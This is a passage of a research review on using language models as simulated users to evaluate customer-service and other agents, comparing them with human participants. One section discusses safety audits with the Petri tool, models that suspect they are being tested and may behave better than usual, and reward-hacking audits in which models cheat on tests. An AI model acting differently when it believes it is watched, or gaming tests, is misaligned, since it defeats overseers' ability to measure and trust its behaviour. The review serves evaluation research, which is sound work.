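Someone who studied only the simulated failures would spend more time correcting the agent's mistakes and less time helping it cope with confused or forgetful customers. But the human figures also have a weakness, because participants were running somebody else's errand from a page of instructions. A person who wants a quieter keyboard is less likely to forget that than a participant who has just read about it. Paid participants may therefore make the agent look worse than its real customers would.

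### A customer who is too easy to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the full benchmark in March 2026 with people as the users and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 people in the United States, in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users.

GPT-4o, one of the 31, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of user turns | People | GPT-4o |
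|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give more information in each turn. For example, UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like a user, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers or email addresses) per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. When the agent asked one person for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273." GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and later restated exactly what it wanted returned and how it wanted the refund. GPT-4o finished in three turns, and the person took eight.

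When the agent found the wrong flight booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one it had found. Simulated users generally complained less than people and changed their approach more. But the figures for these reactions come from searching all user turns for particular words, so they don't show whether the agent had just made an error.

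Zhou, Sun and colleagues score how closely a model matches people on each behavior. They divide twice the smaller of the two values by their sum and multiply by 100, so identical values score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. The researchers average these scores within each of four areas of behavior, then average the four results with a score for calibration and one for how closely the model's survey ratings match people's. This gives an index from 0 to 100. Comparing the three groups of people with each other gives an index of 92.7.

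| User | Communication style | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest, but it predicted the agent's success rates as well as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people but predicted success much worse. So a researcher who wants to estimate an agent's success rate could choose badly by picking the model with the highest index.

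Newer models aren't necessarily better at this either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The GPT models, however, tended to improve with general ability.

Most general-purpose simulated users raised the agent's success rate above the 63.6% it achieved with people, in one case to 77.8%. The four models trained specially to imitate people or users produced lower success rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following complex instructions, not to realism. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

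Simulated users did no better as raters. GPT-5.1 inflated its ratings of how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings by 18%. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's own check successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. Sometimes the check may have rejected a reasonable solution. In other cases the participant, who couldn't see the database, may have believed an agent that had changed the wrong thing.

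### Why the two studies differ

Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues report customers who are generally too easy.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail, evenly spread by difficulty | All 165, retail and airline |
| Participants | US, India, Kenya, Nigeria | US |
| Simulated users compared with people | GPT-4o | 31 models |
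| What sets a task's difficulty | Five runs with GPT-4o as the user | Average over all simulated users |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error of GPT-4o | 15.1 (US) | 9.6 |

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the only clear error in the pessimistic direction comes from tasks that Seshadri and colleagues selected because they failed every time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues average difficulty over many simulated users, so a few unlucky runs with one of them can't put a task in the hardest group. This may also explain part of the difference between 15.1 and 9.6 for the same simulated user.

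The agents could also matter, since GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o and may have coped better with vague or terse customers. The human success rates also come from different mixtures of tasks. The 18 retail tasks include equal numbers of tasks that always succeeded and never succeeded in simulation, unlike the benchmark as a whole.

The participants differed too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which people had played their part badly or answered the survey carelessly. This probably excluded some of the misunderstandings that caused most of the human failures in the other study. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and found 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40, so the filter may also have removed some ordinary, imperfect human behaviour.

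None of these explanations has been tested separately. The simplest test would be to have the same people do the same 18 tasks with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. This would also fill the largest gap in both studies. In each study, people talked to only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly.

### Tutoring, writing, planning and shopping

Dou and colleagues had 107 people talk to nine assistants, so they could check whether simulated and human ratings produce the same order. The participants worked on math problems or wrote documents, then rated the conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the simulated users and, in a separate role, rated the assistants. The researchers divided the results into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each level of math difficulty or with each type of document. They then compared simulated and human ratings with Spearman's ρ,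 which is 1 if the two put the groups in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| Words per message, simulated without a profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, simulated with a profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| ρ, simulated without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ρ, simulated with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
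| ρ, GPT-4o rating the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A profile describes traits such as what the person knows, what they prefer and how they write. The last row shows how well GPT-4o matched human ratings when it read people's real conversations. Replacing these with simulated conversations lowered ρ by only 0.06 in tutoring but by 0.19 in writing, so the simulated users caused more of the disagreement in writing.

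These correlations probably overstate how well simulated users match real ones. Each profile came from the real conversation that the simulated user was supposed to match, and no such conversation exists for a new user. On writing tasks, people also gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak ones from the Phi-3 family. A simulator that always ranked those two last and ordered the rest at random would reach a ρ of about 0.52. The correlation of 0.55 without a profile is therefore poor evidence that simulated users can tell good assistants apart.

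Differences in strategy also appear outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users. The conversations were about planning trips or meals, choosing gifts, or planning how to learn a skill. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An assistant that writes excellent complete plans but loses track of later changes would therefore look better with simulated users than with people. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the people talked to several families of assistant and the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

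In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate particular people. Forty participants each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. A model given a description of each person then repeated the tasks as their "digital twin". The twins matched people well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time. Even the F1 score may be less impressive than it sounds, because a twin that always bought something would also score 0.9 if people bought something in 82% of sessions. Such twins might help a company test whether customers can complete a purchase, but they can't predict what those customers will buy.

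An agent may treat simulated users differently from people even when their writing styles match. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had simulated participants play the board game Othello with help from an AI assistant. Adding 14 real messages to their instructions raised their stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the assistant was less likely to give the correct answer when people thought aloud, and more likely to when simulated participants did. One probable reason is that the simulated participants named exact squares more often and put several things into one message where a person would have written only one.

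Simulated users may leave out friction more generally. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses 1,000 real dialogues from 16 areas of chatbot use as its reference. Simulated users tended not to reproduce the communication problems that real users cause, though how well they did varied by area. This agrees with the customer-service results and suggests that tests with simulated users will usually give scores that are too high, but researchers can't tell from it how much to subtract from a particular score.

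### Old faults and new ones

Several faults of the HomeGrid adviser carry over to dialogue. A simulated customer doesn't see the true state of the database, but it has a complete written account of its own situation, which it never has to remember or look for. It can also omit details or invent them. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations, though this didn't necessarily make the agent fail. Its wording is also uniform, as the long, polite messages show.

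Dialogue makes some omissions less harmful. If GPT-4 left out the location of the fruit, the HomeGrid agent couldn't ask for it, but a customer-service agent can ask for a missing order number. The customer-service agent can't ask about a second request that was never mentioned, however, so leaving out a goal does more harm than leaving out a fact.

An adviser can stay silent for ten steps while the agent carries on, but a customer normally has to answer before the agent can continue. A simulated customer therefore gets the timing wrong by holding back the wrong information in an answer or by ending the conversation at the wrong point.

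Simulated users can have faults with no counterpart in HomeGrid, such as changing their goal halfway through, giving up too early, or accepting a bad result. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel and responded about equally positively whether the agent delivered image files or only prompts. In HomeGrid, an adviser's praise for a wrong result couldn't have opened the bin, because the environment determined when the task was complete.

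Errors can also spread through the conversation. If a simulated user volunteers a detail, the agent skips the question about it, so the user never gives an answer that a person might have got wrong. By the end, the simulated and human conversations may have little in common, even if each simulated reply was plausible. Comparing single replies with what people said at the same point would miss most of this difference.

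### When the agent notices the simulation

An agent could also detect that its user is simulated and behave differently, though its behavior may change even without detecting this. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent used polite wording in 52.0% of its turns with simulated users and about 41% of its turns with people, perhaps because it copied the user's tone.

Most research on agents that notice they are being tested comes from safety audits. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's safety assessment of every Claude model has included Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model simulates a scenario for the model being tested and a "judge" model checks the transcript for bad behavior.

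*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two suspicions a model might have in such an audit, because they bias the result in opposite directions. If a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do if they could have real consequences, so the audit overestimates bad behavior. If it thinks somebody is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, so the audit underestimates bad behavior. In more than half of their runs, most of the models tested considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All but GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

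This shows that current models think about the question, but it doesn't show that they act on the answer. It also concerns simulated services more than simulated users. In a customer-service test, the same two suspicions could make an agent careless about a refund it thinks nobody will receive, or unusually careful to follow the company's policy.

More realistic user messages may not be enough to keep an agent from suspecting a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that giving Petri's auditor a tool for writing more lifelike prompts made single prompts more realistic, but the complete audits were no harder to tell from real use. They were still recognizable by their harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations. If customer-service tests are similar, an agent could recognize a simulated customer who always cooperates, even if the customer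 makes typing errors.

Realistic surroundings help more. Anthropic added measures against this kind of suspicion in *Petri 2.0* (2026). In a later experiment from its fellows program, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task, this raised the average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8% but didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* combined several techniques, including real system prompts and tools, and tripled the realism win rate. The tested models also mentioned much less often that they might be in a test. This is weaker evidence than a change in behavior would be, because a model may notice more than it mentions.

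Simulations of ordinary use seem to raise less suspicion than purpose-built tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. In simulated deployments, all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, and much closer to them than to their values in traditional alignment tests. In tests of its abilities, which resemble τ-bench more than safety audits do, GPT-5.2 also never said that it was in an alignment test.

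No one seems to have directly tested whether a τ-bench agent serves a customer differently because it has recognized a simulation. As a simple first test, researchers could run the same agent and simulated user twice on every task, and tell the agent in one of the runs that the customer is a language model. If the agent's success rate barely changed, recognition would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between 63.6% success with people and 77.8% with the easiest simulated customer.

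## Checking a simulated person against real people, and correcting for the difference

Simulated customers can be too polite and reveal too much. Researchers have tried to correct this by telling the model to be terser, vaguer and less patient, by giving it the habits of real users, and by training it on real users' messages. These remedies change the model's behavior, but there is little evidence that they bring an agent's score with a simulated customer closer to its score with people.

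### Telling the model to act more like a person

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used findings from their study with 451 participants to write a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 τ-bench tasks, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent.

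| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording (share of turns) | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words that come in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertainty (share of turns) | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion (share of turns) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of approach (share of turns) | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Index of similarity to people | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

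The new prompt made the model less polite and slower to reveal information, as intended. But the model also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, and showed less emotion even though the prompt had asked for frustration. A researcher who checked only politeness would have called the prompt an improvement. The experiment used 50 tasks across five levels of difficulty, so some of the rise in calibration error may be due to chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this a small initial experiment and don't rule out that a better prompt would work.

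Models also interpret the same instruction differently. Some τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer how to feel, for example "You are extremely distraught." Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, found that Llama 3-70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." When they removed such instructions from the retail tasks, the agent's success rate rose with all six models they tried as the customer, including by 16.7 points with GPT-4o and 1.8 with GPT-5-mini. A line about the customer's mood can therefore make a benchmark harder by an amount that depends on which model plays the customer.

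### Profiles from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is to copy the habits of real users. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o write a profile of each of 7,275 users. A profile contains up to 15 commands, most with examples from the user's own messages. One command is "Request additional examples or options when unsatisfied", and one of its examples is "share 10 more". The profiles include examples to show how far to take a habit, because commands alone can produce a caricature.

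To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in recreations of 600 real conversations. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated user matched the original person in technical knowledge, personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing. Giving the simulator a profile of the original person raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile, while the average for the other four rose from 6.9% to 33.3%.

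The test may also make the model look slightly better than it is, because for 150 of the 600 conversations, the profile came entirely from the conversation the model was supposed to recreate. Zhu and colleagues removed the quotations from those profiles but kept the commands. The profiles Dou and colleagues used have a similar weakness.

On τ-bench, giving each simulated customer a randomly chosen profile lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points in airline tasks and 3.5 in retail. The effects for individual models ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. The largest loss came with gpt-oss-20b, which Zhu and colleagues say ignores the part of the prompt that contains the profile. If so, the profile can't have caused that loss. Without this model, the average retail loss is 1.1 points.

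If simulated customers are generally too easy, the scores should be lower. But no people did these tasks with the same agent (GPT-4.1), so nobody knows whether the new scores are more accurate. Some of the extra failures look realistic. One terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent canceled four instead of two. Another failure was the simulator's fault. The customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without canceling, but when given an agreeable profile, it accepted the cancellation at the first attempt.

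*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a variation that compresses a conversation into a learned numerical representation and converts that into commands. This means it can also generate new users who resemble the recorded ones.

### Models trained to write as users

A chatbot's training teaches it to write helpful, complete answers, which may be why it plays a customer poorly. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write the user's messages. They started from a version of Llama 3 that hadn't been trained as an assistant and trained it on 343,951 WildChat conversations. The resulting model, UserLM-8B, predicts the user's next message from a general description of the user's goal and the conversation so far. It was also trained to predict a special marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply in each recorded conversation.

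Naous and colleagues used a separate collection of conversations to test whether simulated users stopped where real people had. They scored this with F1, out of 100.

| Simulated user | F1 for ending the conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 15.3 |
| UserLM-1B | 56.8 |
| UserLM-8B | 63.5 |

The prompted models rarely ended a conversation, although they were instructed to once they had what they wanted. A simulated user that rarely leaves gives an agent more chances to repair its mistakes than most people would. UserLM-8B is much better at choosing when to end a conversation, but it is still often wrong. The recordings also show only that a person left, so a model trained on them can't distinguish leaving satisfied from giving up.

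UserLM-8B was also better at staying in its role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B.

On 65 math and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no human results for these tasks. UserLM-8B conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85–87% for the GPT models, and added demands of its own far more often. Real users also add demands, but they judge the result by what they asked for, whereas this test still scored the assistant on the original task. Some of the 17-point drop could therefore come from the simulator's mistakes. UserLM-8B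 writes more like a person than GPT-4o does, but on τ-bench, where human results exist, its calibration error in predicting the agent's success was higher, at 14.0 points compared with 9.6.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and communication style behind a person's response, instead of copying its wording. For a comment on a news story, the model might predict "disagrees with the policy". A second model scores each prediction against the person's real response, and training rewards accurate predictions.

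On six collections of real responses, including news comments and book reviews, HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher than the best alternatives. For conversations with AI assistants, the gain was only 4.3%, from 5.83 to 6.08 out of 100. In a live test, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with simulated ones. HumanLM's response was mostly similar or nearly identical to their own for 55.9% of the participants, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

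A version of HumanLM trained on opinions about Reddit posts had the lowest index of the four specially trained models on τ-bench, at 46.9, with a calibration error of 19.2 points. Such opinions have little in common with customer requests like exchanging a lamp. Training on data from real people seems to help mainly with the kind of behavior in that data.

### How much real behavior is missing

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated users cover the whole range of real ones. A simulator could write believable messages and still play the same kind of person every time.

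Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulated users pursue the same goals. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behavior. If 4% of real users but none of the simulated ones fall into a group of terse, impatient people, the simulator lacks that behavior. They combine the differences across all groups into a single number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if real and simulated users fall into the groups in the same proportions.

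| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, trained on opinions | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other. UserLM-8B did best on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so the comparison may overstate its performance. The version of HumanLM that did badly on τ-bench was among the best on coding here, which is another reason not to assume that a simulator's result in one setting will hold in another.

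Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated some behaviors of coding users well, such as asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. But it produced few terse, businesslike and commanding users, and its simulated users were too friendly and offered greetings and thanks too often.

Randomly choosing one of two models to play the user in each conversation slightly reduced the gap between simulated and real users, but only if the two models behaved differently. Many of the simulators behaved alike. Divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of pairs, and it was usually lowest between models from the same family. If an agent gets the same score with two simulated users, the reason may be that both are unrealistic in the same way.

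### Planting faults to test the checks

The studies above judge simulated users in several ways, including ratings by another model and comparisons of word frequencies. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether such checks detect faults in a simulation. The model GPT-5.6 Terra replayed each user from a set of real sessions twice, once normally and once with one of ten planted faults.

| Planted fault | What the simulated user did |
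|---|---|
| Favoritism | Excused one agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback |
| Permanent dissatisfaction | Stayed critical because the real user had disliked the original agent |
| Approval of broken work | Accepted results with errors or missing parts |
| Early stop | Left before checking the work properly |
| Early disclosure | Put later requirements into the opening messages |
| Different goal | Pursued a plausible alternative to the real goal |
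| Missing constraints | Forgot firm requirements that weren't in the first message |
| Different persona | Wrote in a contrasting style |
| Debugging | Diagnosed technical problems for the agent |
| Different language | Switched language after the first message |

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then applied sets of measures adapted from four earlier projects: *SimulatorArena*, *SWE-Together*, the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, and VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users. A set counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures scored the faulty replays reliably lower than the normal ones. This rule is lenient, because a set with many measures has many chances to detect a fault.

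| Set of measures | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| *SimulatorArena* | 6 of 10 |
| VISTA | 5 of 10 |
| *SWE-Together* | 6 of 10 |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | 0 of 10 |

The measures from *SimulatorArena* failed to detect users with different goals or missing constraints, though neither fault is subtle. VISTA's measures scored some faulty users above normal ones. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared groups of normal users with groups that approved broken work, even VISTA's best measure nearly always scored the faulty group higher.

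The zero in the last row probably reflects what the index by Zhou, Sun and colleagues measures. It compares averages over many conversations for features such as politeness and how many order numbers appear per turn, and a user who approves a broken app could still score well on those.

None of the four sets detected favoritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. They probably missed it because each conversation looks normal when read alone. Real users sometimes forgive errors too, so the favoritism appears only when one compares how the same simulated user treats different agents. Favoritism is about the worst fault a simulated user can have when agents are being ranked, because it helps only one agent. It could also arise by accident. Language models tend to prefer their own writing when they act as judges, and a simulated user might likewise favor an agent built on the same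 model.

### A suite with three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new suite that checks simulated users at three levels.

For the ranking check, a model labels each of the user's reactions. The agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or ends the session, and loses one when the user corrects or rejects something. The agent's score is the total divided by the number of reactions. For example, four acceptances, two corrections and an ending give (4 + 1 − 2) / 7, or 0.43. The suite then checks whether these scores put the agents in the same order as a reference ranking. Counting every ending in the agent's favor is odd, because people also leave when they have given up.

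The population level compares simulated users as a group with real users as a group. One of its four parts adds up the overlap between their actions. If real users accept 30% of the time and ask for changes 70% of the time, while simulated users do each half the time, the overlap is 30 + 50 = 80 out of 100. Another checks whether an agent's error raises the chance of criticism by about as much with simulated users as with real ones. The other two compare features such as message length and the share of information that comes from the user.

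The individual level checks whether a replay keeps the original person's goal, constraints and persona. In one example, a real user chose to make YouTube videos about alternate history, but the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and *SWE-Together* gave the replay full marks for keeping the goal, while the new suite reported a major change. Which result is right is debatable, because the real user had picked the topic from the agent's suggestions and the simulated user was talking to a different agent.

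The new suite detected all ten faults, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the suite, and some of the detections were weak. For early stopping, the normal replay scored higher than the faulty one in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. Users who stopped early even tended to score better on the population measures, because normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off made the sessions look more realistic. The suite is also a poor filter for single replays. A threshold strict enough to exclude 95% of replays with faults at the individual level would also exclude 90% of the normal ones.

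Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. The first, third and fourth in the table use the team's own method, which gives a model a detailed profile of the person.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| *SimulatorArena* | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
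| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| *τ²-Bench* | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator scores best at every level. Terra matches individuals most closely but has one of the lowest population scores, partly because it is too technical. It included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. One real user complained that an app was "just like not updating", while Terra, playing the same person, told the agent which function calls to fix. This help leaves the agent with less debugging to do than the real user would.

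All eight authors are affiliated with Arena, a company known for ranking AI models by people's votes. Arena could benefit from evidence that existing automatic checks are inadequate, and the researchers' own simulator scored highest overall, by one point. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but it would be good for another group to repeat the test with faults it chose itself.

### Customers who meet a bad shop assistant

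A simulated user should also react when an agent gets worse. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) recorded people shopping for clothes with two AI assistants, one helpful and one deliberately bad. The bad one misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched a catalog with partial information. The participants didn't know which assistant they had. Afterwards, they marked how they had felt at every turn of each conversation. The dataset contains 4,146 conversations with 897 people.

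People noticed the difference between the good assistant and the bad one. Average satisfaction fell from 0.38 with the good assistant to 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. A smaller share of people accepted a recommendation from the bad assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

Meshi and Goldman (2026) tested three simulated shoppers based on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to quit if it became too annoyed. The second received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was trained on human conversations. In the key test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant, but the shoppers talked to the bad one. The prompted shopper stayed unnaturally polite and patient, while the other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations,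 as people had.

This supports learning from real conversations more strongly than a similarity score does, because the simulated shoppers had to cope with something new. But the test was easy in one respect, because the bad assistant was deliberately made bad. A simulated shopper that can tell it from a good one might not distinguish between two agents whose scores are a few points apart. A program trained to spot simulated conversations also still recognized nearly all of them.

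Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) check simulated users differently. They train assistants that differ only in the simulated user they practice with, then have 283 people compare the assistants. This measures whether a simulated user is useful for training, not whether its scores are accurate.

### Correcting the score with a small human sample

A biased simulated user can still be useful if researchers measure the bias. The method for doing this, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, who also co-wrote the planted-fault study, Bates and colleagues. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that the method first makes an estimate from many predictions, then corrects the bias using a smaller set of cases with known true values. Here, the predictions are results with simulated users and the true values are results with people.

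In an invented example, an agent completes 70% of 2,000 tasks with a simulated user. On 200 further tasks from the same pool, researchers test it with both the simulated user and a person. It completes 72% with the simulated user and 61% with people, so testing with the simulated user overstates the completion rate by 11 points. The corrected estimate for the 2,000 tasks is 70 − 11 = 59%.

How precise this is depends on how often the two kinds of user disagree about a task. If D is the share of the 200 tasks that succeed with one and fail with the other, the standard error is

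√[0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + (D − 0.11²) / 200].

Suppose the results with the simulated user and with the person differ on 15% of the tasks, with the agent succeeding on 26 tasks only with the simulated user and on 4 only with the person. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 2.8 points, compared with about 3.5 for the 200 human results alone. The table also includes 45% disagreement, at which success with the simulated user is unrelated to success with people.

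| Tasks on which the users disagree | Simple correction | Weighted correction | Human results alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.8 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 25% | 3.6 points | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 45% | 4.8 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

In this example, once the users disagree on more than about 23% of tasks, a researcher would do better to ignore the 2,000 simulated results than to use them with the simple correction.

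A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this risk by giving the simulated results a weight. The estimate becomes 61 + w × (70 − 72), where w is 1 for the simple correction and 0 if the simulated results are useless, in which case they have no effect on the estimate. With 25% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.45 and the estimate is 60.1%. Researchers have to estimate the weight from the same 200 tasks, which loses some precision, so the figures for the weighted correction are slightly optimistic.

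Even a good proxy saves only a moderate amount of human work. Reaching a standard error of 2.8 points with people alone would take about 300 tasks, so the simulated results replace about 100 human conversations. Human conversations cost about $11 each overall in the study by Dou and colleagues, so this would save about $1,100. The 2,200 simulated conversations would cost about $220.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using only some predictions, such as simulated results, can work better than using all of them if the rest are misleading. A simulated customer might predict real customers' behavior well on airline tasks but poorly on retail tasks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning studies that combine predictions with real data.

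The correction also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The 200 tasks must be a random sample of the same pool as the 2,000. If researchers choose them by difficulty instead, they need to correct each difficulty level separately and weight the result by that level's share of the pool. The people must resemble the agent's eventual users, because *Lost in Simulation* found that the same simulated customer matches some groups much better than others.

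Each new agent needs its own human sample, because the simulated user's errors may affect its score more or less than they affect other agents' scores. If two agents' corrected estimates come from separate human samples and each has a standard error of 2.8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The same method would work for advice in HomeGrid. Researchers could run 2,000 episodes with GPT-4 as the adviser, then run 200 pairs of episodes, one with GPT-4 and one with a person, with both episodes in a pair starting from the same position. That would give a corrected score, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-4's advice resembles a person's.

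### What a study should report

Readers can judge a score obtained with a model adviser only if they know what the adviser did. Most of this information takes almost no effort to collect, because the program already has it.

- **The template set.** This includes the full text of the templates and any rewordings, which of them the adviser saw, and what the expert behind them knew that a person wouldn't. Without a template set, the equivalent is the full instructions to the model.
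- **Content recall.** Researchers should give it separately for hindsight and foresight and for each agent, along with the share of content that the adviser added. For a simulated user, the equivalent is which facts reached the agent, and whether they came before the agent had asked for them.
- **The silence rate.** One figure isn't enough, because silence after a mistake can mean something different from silence after a right move. A study of dialogue should report how conversations ended instead.
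- **The adviser's model and version.** "GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4" is too vague, since changing the adviser can move an agent's score by more than the gap between competing agents. The exact prompt and settings belong here too.
- **Results with a second adviser.** It should come from a different model family, as relatives tend to behave alike. If the agents change places, the ranking depends on the adviser.
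- **Results with some people.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulated users and having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The report should say who the people were, what they knew about the agent, and whether the ranking and main conclusions held. Researchers who use human conversations to improve a simulated user need different ones to test it.
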